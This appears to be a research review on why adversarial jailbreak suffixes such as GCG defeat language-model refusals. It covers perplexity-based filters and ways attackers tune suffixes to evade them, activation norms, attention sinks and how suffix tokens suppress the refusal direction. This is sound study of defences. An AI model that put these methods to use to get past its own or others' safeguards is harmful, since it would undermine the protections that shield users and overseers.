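If nonsense tokens produce strange activations, the effect should be strongest on the suffix itself, but it has to reach the template tokens after the suffix to influence the start of the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and the attacks consistently failed. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* measures activations at the last token before the reply, which is a better place than the suffix to test whether the effect gets that far.

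The result for a suffix also depends on how researchers combine the measurements from its tokens. Suppose 1% of ordinary tokens exceed some threshold. A 20-token string then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 500-token role-play prompt has a 99% chance. If researchers report only the most extreme token, long fluent jailbreaks will look more unusual simply because they are long.

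Each layer needs its own reference set because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. The place within the layer also matters. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that in Mistral-7B the residual stream has a norm of 22.0 and the attention output has a norm of 0.79, so a displacement of length 1 is about 5% of the residual stream's norm and 127% of the attention output's. If researchers test 32 layers and report the most striking one, the difference they find may also be due to chance. To guard against this, *TrajGuard* chooses its eight layers using jailbreaks that share no prompts or templates with the test set.

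Normalisation removes differences in the length of activation vectors, so only measurements taken before it can test the claim about their size. Measurements taken after it show whether the next block receives unusual input.

Whether an activation counts as unusual depends most on the reference set. Compared with natural text from books and websites, any chat prompt might look unusual because of its template. Compared with benign requests, a plain harmful request may look unusual even without a suffix. Refused harmful requests are the best reference for isolating the suffix's effect, but activations that differ from theirs could just be closer to those of benign requests. *Revisiting JBShield* pools harmless and harmful prompts into one reference set, while *TrajGuard* keeps them separate.

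*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* draws a ball that contains 80% of 8,556 activations from harmful requests, then counts how many jailbreak activations fall inside it. Since the ball leaves out a fifth of the harmful requests, the share of jailbreaks inside should be compared with 80%, not 100%.

The paper also shows how a small sample can mislead. With 60 activations of each type from one middle layer, a plot in the style of an earlier study placed jailbreaks between harmful and benign requests. With 500 of each type, the jailbreaks clustered on the harmful side. Both plots used t-SNE, which reduces activations to two dimensions. It preserves local neighbourhoods but distorts the overall layout, so even the larger plot can't be used to measure how far apart the groups are.

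### Controls

A working suffix differs from an ordinary prompt in several ways at once. It is unreadable, it contains unusual tokens, a search selected it, and it stops the model refusing. Different controls separate these properties:

- Random strings with the same number of tokens show how much strangeness comes from being unreadable. If they displace activations as far as a suffix does but the model still refuses, displacement alone is not enough.
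- Failed suffixes from the same search share whatever odd habits the search has. If they are as strange as the successful ones, strangeness doesn't explain success.
- Token-by-token similar strings replace each token with one of similar meaning or frequency, or keep the tokens and shuffle them. They test whether the exact sequence matters.
- Fluent jailbreaks with the same success and length show whether strange activations accompany jailbreaks in general or only gibberish ones.

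Ben-Tov and colleagues come close to this design in their study of attention. They compare GCG suffixes with random characters and words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, demands for a harmless opening, and handwritten demands for compliance. They also separate failed GCG attacks in which the model starts with "Sure" from other failures. In another experiment, they pair 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction, so the two groups don't differ in how hard the requests are.

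Harmless requests with jailbreak text attached are also a useful comparison. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a detector on plain harmful and benign requests, then tested it on benign requests inside jailbreak templates. It flagged 78% of them as harmful. After they added benign requests in templates to the training data, it flagged none. A distance measure could likewise respond to the template instead of the jailbreak.

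Matching length is awkward because AutoDAN's prompts are much longer than a suffix. Researchers can search for longer suffixes, shorten the fluent prompts, or pad the shorter prompt with neutral text. Each option changes something besides length. Padding, for example, gives the model more tokens to attend to, which may weaken the attack.

### Why success is hard to match

The same search can have very different success rates on different models. Bosco and Srinivasan ran GCG for 500 steps with 20-token suffixes, each optimised for one request. The attack success rate was 41.0% on Mistral-7B, 6.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. With this search budget, there are very few successful suffixes to measure on Qwen and none on Llama.

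Running the search for longer on Llama might produce some successes, but those suffixes would also have gone through more selection. If their activations looked stranger than Mistral's, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the model or the longer search. Keeping only the successes is also a problem, because they probably come disproportionately from requests the model was already likely to answer.

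The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. The 41.0% success rate on Mistral comes from Llama Guard. A second judge, ShieldGemma, rated only 16.0% of the same 100 attacks as successful. Switching from Llama Guard to ShieldGemma therefore moves at least 25 suffixes from the successful group to the failed group, which could change any comparison of activations between the groups.

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately. Published rates for GCG and PAIR can easily fail the first condition. A method whose attempts each succeed 10% of the time will have a reported rate of about 96% if any success among 30 independent attempts counts, while a single suffix that works 10% of the time would score 10%.

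Two methods with the same average success rate can also differ on individual requests. If both succeed half the time, one might always work on half the requests while the other works half the time on every request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 requests and varied the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in replies. Raising it barely changed the average success rate of a single attempt until the highest values, but the success probabilities of individual requests became much more varied.

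The safest comparison pairs attacks on the same model and request, with the same judge and number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B still has no pairs to compare at that number of attempts, so conclusions about activations may rest mostly on models that are easy to jailbreak.

### When broken replies count as jailbreaks

Many studies score attacks by searching replies for refusal strings. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* uses a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A reply that contains any of these strings counts as a refusal, and any other reply counts as a successful jailbreak. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it counts a reply that just repeats one word a hundred times as a success. It can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer includes an apology.

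In noise flooding, strong noise should eventually make the model's output incoherent, and refusal-string scoring would count that output as a jailbreak. In one example from the same paper, a large random displacement led the model to introduce a slide presentation about exploiting software vulnerabilities. The paper marks this response as jailbroken, though the opening it prints contains no exploit.

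Bosco and Srinivasan show how large the error can be. They pushed Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream along the refusal direction, which should make the model refuse more often. A push of 5% of the activation's length lowered measured attack success from 27.5% to 7.5%, and every reply stayed coherent. A push of 15% raised it to 100%, but every reply was incoherent text rather than a harmful answer.

Using a trained classifier as the judge doesn't necessarily solve this. In a test of another defence on the Falcon-Mamba model, Llama Guard scored 100% of the attacks as successful, although only about a tenth of the replies passed a check for repetition. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* instead counts disrupted output as a successful defence. Whether a broken reply counts for or against noise flooding can therefore depend on how the study scores it.

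A fair test would count refusals, coherent harmful answers and broken replies separately. Ben-Tov and colleagues partly do this with a classifier that grades the quality of the harmful answer from 0 to 1. They label scores of at least 0.65 as successes, scores of at most 0.35 as failures, and the rest as borderline. But coherence is hard to define. Bosco and Srinivasan applied two automatic checks to 750 replies, one based on repeated words and the other on both repeated words and repeated word pairs. The checks gave the same result for 88.1% of the replies, and most of the disagreements involved repeated phrases or very short replies.

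## How improbable are the suffixes as text?

Anyone can estimate how improbable a text is by running it through a small language model, without seeing inside the model under attack. If strange text causes strange activations, improbability is an obvious first sign of them. Researchers measured the suffixes' improbability soon after GCG appeared, mostly because they wanted to filter them out.

### Perplexity and its dilution

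The standard measure is perplexity. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/20 and 1/100. The perplexity is the fourth root of $2\times10\times20\times100$, or about 14. On average, the model predicts this text about as well as if it had to guess among 14 equally likely tokens at every step. Some papers report the logarithm instead, which here is about 2.65.

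Because perplexity is an average over tokens, a suffix raises the perplexity of a longer prompt less. For example, a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 might follow a request with a perplexity of 50. If the request also has 20 tokens, the whole prompt has a perplexity of $\sqrt{50\times10{,}000}$, or about 707. If the request has 480 tokens, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 62 and looks like ordinary text by this measure.

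A windowed filter avoids this by computing perplexity separately for short stretches, often of 10 tokens, and flagging the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one 10-token window, so the highest window perplexity is close to 10,000 for both prompts. A 10-token suffix might fall half in one window and half in the next, which would lower each window's perplexity to about 707. Sliding the window one token at a time ensures that some window covers the whole suffix. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a 10-token sliding window to language models' answers, with a threshold that wrongly flags at most 5% of normal answers. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* examines single tokens and uses their context to locate the improbable stretch.

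### The first filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of prompts using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests and collected 1,407 prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt with an optimised suffix was above 200. These figures include the request, so the suffixes alone were even more improbable. For example, if a 15-token request has a perplexity of 50 and the whole prompt has a perplexity of 1,000, a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of about 9,500.

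The search started from a placeholder of 20 exclamation marks. Prompts that still had this placeholder did not work as jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's tests. They scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. A model can therefore assign high probability to a string that looks like nonsense to a person.

For comparison, they scored almost 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets of questions, instructions, conversations and code requests. Well-formed English mostly had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the GCG prompts. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially those containing foreign words, formulas, code or spelling mistakes. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), which also used GPT-2, misspelling the last word of "This film is good" as "goodd" raised the perplexity from 137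 to 1,045.

A perplexity threshold alone therefore causes many false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas rated filters by their F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first. Thresholds of 400 and 1,000 scored 83.3% and 87.2%. A classifier that used both perplexity and length reached 94.2%, because the most improbable ordinary prompts are short, unlike requests with a suffix. In the test set, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose perplexity resembles that of ordinary text.

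These measurements are little help in explaining why suffixes work. Alon and Kamfonas classified prompts by intent, not by whether they got past a model's defences, so we can't tell from their results whether successful suffixes are more improbable than failed ones.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, optimised 20-token suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together, then tested them on five open chat models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. They computed perplexity with these models instead of GPT-2. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in the benchmark, so all of those requests passed. At most 1% of the requests with suffixes passed when the filter measured the whole prompt, and none passed when it measured 10-token windows.

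The filters also flagged harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, with large differences between models:

| Model | Attack success with suffix | Success without suffix | Harmless prompts flagged, whole prompt | Harmless prompts flagged, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5–6% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
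| Guanaco | 96% | 31% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| MPT-Chat | 12% | not given | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | not given | 4.4% | 2.5% |

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for more probable suffixes. Jain and colleagues tested this by adding a perplexity term to the GCG objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

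With $\alpha=0.1$, almost all attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and average success fell to 32%. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the attack ineffective. Suffixes of 10 tokens did better at the same setting. Their average success rate was 52%, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. So in 2023, GCG had trouble finding suffixes that were both probable and effective.

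### Newer measurements

Later studies mostly agree that GCG's output is highly improbable. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) used Llama-3.2-1B to measure the perplexity of 128 strings from a GCG-based method. The strings were fingerprints (secret prompts that a model's owner uses to recognise copies of the model), not jailbreaks. Perplexity separated them almost perfectly from real user queries.

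Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) asked in *Mask-GCG* whether an attack needs all the tokens in its suffix. They multiplied each token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model's input, by a mask, a learned number between 0 and 1. The objective penalizes a high average mask, so a mask stays high only if its token helps the attack. The method then prunes tokens with low masks and restores them if pruning increases the loss.

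Across Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B, Mask-GCG shortened plain GCG suffixes by only 4.1% on average when they started with 20 tokens and 7.5% when they started with 30. In a sample of 600 suffixes scored by GPT-2, the median perplexity was 4,583.5 for GCG and 3,486.4 for Mask-GCG, a fall of 24%. Because perplexity is an exponential, this corresponds to an increase of only about 0.27 in the average log-probability per token, from −8.43 to −8.16. The suffixes were still far less probable than ordinary sentences.

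Average attack success stayed at 77% for 20-token suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for 30-token ones. With 20 tokens, success rose from 58% to 68% on Llama-2-7B and fell from 74% to 66% on Llama-2-13B. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, scored by searching for refusal phrases, and Mu and colleagues found no statistically significant change. Making the suffixes modestly less improbable therefore did not noticeably weaken the attack, but the change was too small to show what would happen if they became fluent.

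Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (May 2026) compared the perplexity of prompts from several jailbreak methods, again using GPT-2. AutoDAN's readable prompts averaged 142 when made for Llama 2 and 105 when made for Vicuna, about the same as "This film is good". Prompts from the study's own generator, a language model trained to rewrite harmful requests fluently, averaged 24 to 39.

Surprisingly, prompts from AmpleGCG, a model trained to produce GCG-type suffixes in bulk, had an average perplexity of only 40 to 43. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands that Mu and colleagues measured with the same scorer. The ordinary text of the request is unlikely to have lowered the average this much. Even at a perplexity of 20, the request would need about 130 tokens to offset a typical 20-token GCG suffix, and harmful requests in these benchmarks are usually one sentence. Repetition could be responsible,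 as it was for the exclamation marks, but we can't tell from the averages. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence that gibberish suffixes have become probable. In the same comparison, two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier for malicious prompts, flagged every AmpleGCG prompt, so low perplexity did not prevent detection.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not directly comparable. Models learn different probabilities and split text into different tokens. A rare fragment that is one token for Llama may be three for GPT-2, and the second and third may be easy to predict after the first. We therefore can't tell from the median of 4,583.5 whether a suffix is more or less probable than random tokens. We would need to score both kinds of string with the same model.

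### Optimised nonsense against random nonsense

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) makes this comparison for stand-alone prompts rather than suffixes. It uses GCG to find 20-token strings that make a model reproduce a chosen sentence word for word. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and AdvBench, a collection of harmful texts. The search succeeded for 40% of Wikipedia sentences and 55% of harmful ones on Llama-2-7B, and for 66% and 81% on Vicuna-7B. The models' safety training evidently did not make harmful sentences harder to elicit with these prompts.

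Cherepanova and Zou then compared the optimised prompts for Llama-2-7B with random tokens and with natural prompts, which asked the model to repeat the sentence:

| Prompt | Average log perplexity | Equivalent perplexity | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised nonsense | 11.73 ± 0.60 | about 124,000 | 13.08 |
| Random tokens | 11.56 ± 0.86 | about 105,000 | 13.35 |
| Natural prompts | 4.10 ± 1.12 | about 60 | 12.06 |

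The paper calls the first measure perplexity, but its formula and values suggest that it is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Uniformly random tokens have an expected log perplexity of at least the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.4 for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. On this measure, the optimised prompts are about as improbable as random ones, since the difference of 0.17 is much smaller than the spread within either group.

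Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next token is once we know the current one:

$$H(Y\mid X)=-\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}.$$

Cherepanova and Zou joined the prompts of each kind into one text and estimated the probabilities from that text, not from a language model. Low entropy therefore means that the prompts resemble one another, in that certain tokens tend to follow certain others. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the prompts. The two results are compatible if optimised prompts share patterns that ordinary text doesn't have.

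By this measure, the optimised prompts are about a fifth of the way from random tokens to natural prompts. The ranking is more reliable than the values. If a token occurs $c$ times in a text, the estimated entropy of the next token is at most $\log c$. An average of 13 would require tokens that each occur thousands of times, but 800 prompts of 20 tokens contain only 16,000 tokens, so the actual calculation probably differed from the published formula. The natural prompts also all began with the same instruction, which would lower their entropy.

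Other results also suggest that the optimised prompts have some structure. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, but the number of shared tokens did not predict success.

Cherepanova and Zou also used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to plot each prompt's last-token activation after the final layer in two dimensions. For both Llama-2 models, successful optimised prompts, random prompts and natural prompts formed separate groups. For both Vicuna models, the optimised prompts lay between the random and natural ones. Prompts from AutoPrompt, an older search method, fell in the same group as GCG's, although AutoPrompt succeeded on only 15% of Wikipedia sentences and GCG on 40%.

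So two kinds of prompt that are equally improbable can produce different activations. Like t-SNE plots, these plots can't show which kind's activations are further from ordinary ones. Some of the separation may also come from the reply the model is about to give rather than from the prompt. The last activation determines the first token of the reply. The plot includes only optimised prompts that produced their target, while random strings usually lead the model to reply that the question makes no sense.

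Small edits broke most of the successful optimised prompts. Removing or replacing one token made over 70% of them fail, changing two or more made over 90% fail, and removing the punctuation made 97% fail. An edited prompt is still nonsense and should be about as improbable as before, so the exact tokens matter much more than the improbability. This test is stricter than a jailbreak test, though, because the model had to reproduce a particular sentence. A suffix that only has to stop a refusal may still work after more edits.

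The optimised prompts also made the reply very predictable. After a successful prompt for a Wikipedia sentence, Llama-2-7B gave the target a perplexity of about 1.8 per token, compared with about 6.7 when the prompt just asked for the sentence to be repeated. On Vicuna, the plain instruction did better. The search selected prompts for this effect, so the confident prediction is not surprising in itself, but a model overwhelmed by noise should be unsure what comes next. When the target was itself a string of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time, so the reply apparently has to be fairly probable text even when the prompt is not.

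### Neither sufficient nor necessary

A suffix's improbability cannot by itself explain whether it causes a jailbreak. Random strings are as improbable as optimised ones, but Cherepanova and Zou found that they usually get a confused reply. This is only indirect evidence about suffixes, because the random strings were not attached to harmful requests, and random edits to a request can sometimes weaken refusal. Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their suffixes were highly improbable under all five models tested, but they raised attack success on Vicuna from about 6% to 79%, while success on ChatGLM was only 4%. On Falcon, which answered 78% of the harmful requests without a suffix, adding one slightly lowered success.

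Jailbreaks don't have to be improbable text, and ordinary language often works. PAIR's readable prompts succeeded on most requests to Vicuna-13B. Hossain and colleagues combined 125 harmful requests with 912 sets of rhetorical tactics, such as forceful language and deceptive framing. Four open models answered between 41% and 71% of the resulting prompts without refusing. The WildGuard classifier, a stricter judge, rated 15% to 57% of the replies as harmful.

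Improbability could still help an attack without being sufficient or necessary. When Jain and colleagues tried to make GCG's suffixes more probable, success fell as the weight on perplexity rose. Improbability may have been helping the attack, but the number of available strings explains the result just as well. At most $P^n$ strings of $n$ tokens can have a perplexity of $P$ or less, because each has a probability of at least $P^{-n}$ and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, and at most $60^{20}$ of them, or about $10^{36}$, have a perplexity of 60 or less. A search that ignores fluency will therefore almost certainly end in gibberish, even if gibberish works no better than fluent text. Requiring fluency leaves far fewer strings to choose from, and a search that changes one token at a time may not find the ones that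 work. AutoDAN avoids much of this difficulty by starting from readable text.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for distinguishing uniformly random tokens from text generated by the reference model. A working suffix and a useless random string both fall on the random side of that test, so perplexity works well for filtering out suffixes but poorly for explaining why some of them work.

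We also can't infer the size of activations from perplexity alone. A model predicts each token before processing it, using the activations at earlier positions. High perplexity means the model gave the actual tokens low probability, but those tokens' own activations could be large, small or ordinary. Most current models also normalise the final activation, so its size has no effect on perplexity. And most of these studies calculate perplexity with GPT-2 rather than the attacked model.

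## Do the suffixes produce unusually large activations?

Improbable text doesn't necessarily produce large activations, so testing the claim about size requires measurements from inside the model. The obvious test would compare the norms of residual-stream activations on GCG suffixes with those on fluent jailbreaks that succeed about as often. We know of no published study that does this, so the question is still open. The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns where large activations come from in general and how much attention suffixes receive.

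### The nearest measurement

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* comes closest to the comparison we need. As mentioned earlier, it found broadly similar magnitudes for benign and jailbreak prompts, based on log-scale plots of the average norm at each layer and token position. The jailbreaks were mostly handwritten prompts, such as role play and instructions to ignore safety rules, so the result suggests that fluent jailbreaks have fairly ordinary norms. They included no PAIR prompts or GCG suffixes, so we still can't compare them with gibberish suffixes.

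These plots could also hide a few very large activations. Suppose that at some position the norm is 50 for 99 prompts and 1,000 for one. The average is 59.5, which looks almost the same as 50 on a logarithmic scale that also covers values in the hundreds. The norms of individual tokens would be more informative, especially since large activations usually occur on only a few tokens.

### Large activations in ordinary text

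Most language models produce some very large activations on ordinary text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a coordinate of the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, Llama-2-7B has about 40,000 coordinates at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive.

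| Model | Largest magnitude | Second largest | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or newline |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" |

Massive activations can be larger still in newer models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 3's exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and caused numerical errors.

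Massive activations appear in the same few coordinates whatever the text. Llama-2-7B has two such coordinates, with average values of about 2,557 and −1,507. A token with both has a norm of about 2,970, almost all of it from these two values.

Those two numbers carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. When they instead replaced the activations with their averages over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.9%. The model depends on these values but uses them as constants, so a very large norm can be part of its ordinary operation.

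Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found that the average norm of first tokens in Llama-2-7B jumped from 3.5 to 932 in a single feed-forward block in the second layer, while ordinary later tokens averaged about 47. They also collected every activation with a norm above 500 from 1,000 rows of Wikipedia text. These all pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs.

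The feed-forward block produces this jump only if its input has a large component along one particular direction. First tokens' activations were about 3.5 long at that point, and their component along this direction was about 1.5. A random vector of the same length would typically have a component of about 0.05. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger further, to a single coordinate of the block's input, whose position is fixed for each model. Massive activations appear when the value of that coordinate passes a threshold.

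This matters for noise flooding because a suffix would need to activate a specific trigger to set off the jump, and undirected noise is unlikely to do that. Wang and colleagues also placed random vectors that matched no token at the start of the input. The norms of these vectors grew large too, but so did those of almost every real token in that position, which suggests that position mattered more than strangeness.

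### A problem for comparisons

Massive activations can easily distort a comparison of norms. If the first token of a 50-token prompt has a norm of 932 and the rest have norms of 47, the average norm is about 65. In a 500-token prompt with the same norms, the average is about 49. A short request with a suffix would therefore have an average norm a third larger than a long role-play prompt, even if the suffix had no effect on the size of any activation. If one full stop in the short prompt also had a norm of 932, the average would rise to about 82.

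Whether a full stop produces massive activations may depend on the set-up. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop when the text has no special marker at the beginning. When there is a marker, they occur there instead. In Llama-2-7B, only the first full stop or newline has them, so if the request or chat template already contains one, punctuation in a suffix probably won't produce them.

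A fair comparison would therefore use the same template for every prompt, report the first token separately and count how many other tokens have massive activations. It would also report the norm without the few massive coordinates, because a suffix might add a massive activation on one token or make all the other coordinates moderately larger. The second result would be much closer to what noise flooding predicts, but it could easily go unnoticed in the ordinary norm.

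### Why large activations attract attention

Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning. At each position, an attention head gives every available token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector that the head would copy from it, the weight and the output are

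$$A_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output}=\sum_i A_i v_i.$$

Sun and colleagues found that in the layers after massive activations appear, most attention scores are negative, while tokens with massive activations get slightly positive scores. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns this gap into a large difference in attention weight. If one token scores 1 and 49 others score −4, the one token receives about 75% of the attention.

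A sink can still contribute very little when it receives three quarters of the attention. Suppose its vector $v_i$ has length 0.1 and those of the other tokens have length 1. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.075, while the other tokens together can contribute one of length up to 0.25. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) summarises earlier work in which early tokens received high attention but had short vectors $v_i$. A head that has nothing useful to copy can put its attention on a sink and change the residual stream very little.

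An activation with a norm of 932 can give such a short vector because normalisation removes its overall size before the attention block receives it, leaving only the direction. The large size matters mainly because the massive coordinates are so much larger than the others that the direction is almost the same for every high-norm token. The model can therefore learn to give that direction a high score and a short vector $v_i$.

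Researchers disagree about whether sinks contribute so little. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that also process images, cites one account in which the sink is a way to do nothing, and another in which it contains structured information about the whole input and influences the output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) proposes that massive activations control how much tokens mix, and that mixing is limited in the middle layers.

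An attention sink also doesn't prove that a token has a massive activation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that sinks in GPT-2-type models arise from the interaction of three components, but that models lacking any one of them still develop sinks. Different architectures may therefore form sinks in different ways. A large norm is a plausible explanation for a suffix token that attracts a lot of attention, but someone would still have to measure the norm.

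### Unnatural strings that do enlarge activations

Some unnatural strings produce very large activations. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that repeat one token many times in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. Models often fail to continue the repetition and instead produce unrelated text, which may include their training data.

Yona and colleagues explain this through the circuit that creates the sink at the first token. In Llama-2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can only attend to itself, and this marks it as the first. A neuron in the next layer detects this mark and adds very large values to the token's activation. When a token has been repeated often enough, almost everything it can attend to is a copy of itself. The first attention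 layer's output is then almost the same as for a single token on its own, so the neuron responds to the repeated tokens too.

The effect took about 450 repetitions in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Some tokens did not produce it at all in Llama-2. Switching off the responsible neurons greatly reduced the norms, so these neurons play a causal role.

A GCG suffix normally has 20 tokens, far fewer than these thresholds, but Yona and colleagues also found short strings that enlarge activations in Llama-2. They grouped tokens by which attention head identifies them as first or not first. Two different tokens from the same group were enough to produce high norms. In one example, the two tokens had norms of 18.4 and 16.5 after the feed-forward block, much higher than any other token except the beginning-of-sequence marker.

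One of these groups consists mostly of word fragments, which are also common in GCG suffixes. A search could plausibly find such a combination, but would keep it only if it lowered the loss. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often these combinations work, and they were not looking for jailbreaks. They describe output that drifts into unrelated text, whereas in a jailbreak the model has to stay on the topic of the request.

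Their repair reset the neuron, at every position after the first, to the value it has when there is no sink. This prevented the failure on repeated tokens and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points. Researchers could test the size claim directly by applying the same repair to prompts with GCG suffixes. If the suffixes stopped working, the large activations would probably be part of the mechanism. Suffixes that still worked would not need large activations of this kind.

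### Rarely trained tokens

The vocabulary may also cause abnormal activations. Developers usually train the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that some tokens may therefore rarely or never occur in the model's training data. These are often called glitch tokens because they can lead to invented facts or garbled output. The paper also mentions that attackers might use them to get around safety training by pushing the model outside its training distribution.

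GCG chooses tokens by their effect on the loss, regardless of how common they are, so it might use glitch tokens more often than ordinary text does. These tokens are rarely trained, but that doesn't necessarily give them large embeddings. Training changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs, except that some training procedures also steadily shrink all weights. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore stays at its random initial value or shrinks, so there is no reason to expect it to be unusually large, and it is at least as likely to be small.

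*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that most glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space. Their position is therefore unusual, but we can't infer their length from it. The effect may continue inside the model. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a study called GlitchProber, in which glitch tokens caused significant deviations in attention patterns and in the intermediate layers. These results are better evidence that rare tokens make activations strange than that they make them large.

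Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence on size. They removed all the attention blocks from Llama-2-7B, gave the model each token in its vocabulary separately, and measured the norm after the second layer. Four of the five largest norms belonged to delimiters and the beginning-of-sequence marker. If rarely trained tokens had extreme norms by themselves, we would expect them to fill the top of this list. The test doesn't show whether rarely trained tokens produce large activations in combination, because it removed attention, the only way tokens affect one another.

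### Do suffix tokens become sinks?

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 study, found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. The results held across several models and methods of finding suffixes.

Both figures are relative changes, and each is the largest observed. A 276% increase would raise a success rate of 10% to 37.6%, and an 84% decrease would lower a rate of 50% to 8%. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the 276% increase must have started from a rate below 27%. It therefore shows that stronger sinks can help a fairly weak attack a lot, but not how much they help an attack that already succeeds most of the time.

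This is probably the best indirect evidence that some suffix tokens have large activations, because sinks and massive activations often occur together. But punctuation and chat-template tokens also become sinks in ordinary prompts. If a suffix token has a massive activation for the same reason a full stop does, an activation of that size is normal for the model. The suffix might still be unusual in how many sinks it creates or in what those sinks contribute.

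A suffix sink could weaken refusal by taking attention away from the request or by adding something that opposes refusal. The first would work even if the sinks contributed nothing. Suppose a template token gives 50% of its attention to the request, and new sinks in the suffix then take 60% of its total attention. If the remaining weights shrink in proportion, the request keeps only 20%. The study supports the second explanation, as it found that the sinks' contributions lie along the refusal direction and reduce the refusal signal further with each layer.

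This kind of disturbance has a consistent direction and builds up over many layers, unlike undirected noise. It may be small in any one layer. If so, suffix sinks differ from the harmless sinks described above because what attention copies from them affects refusal, not because their activations are larger.

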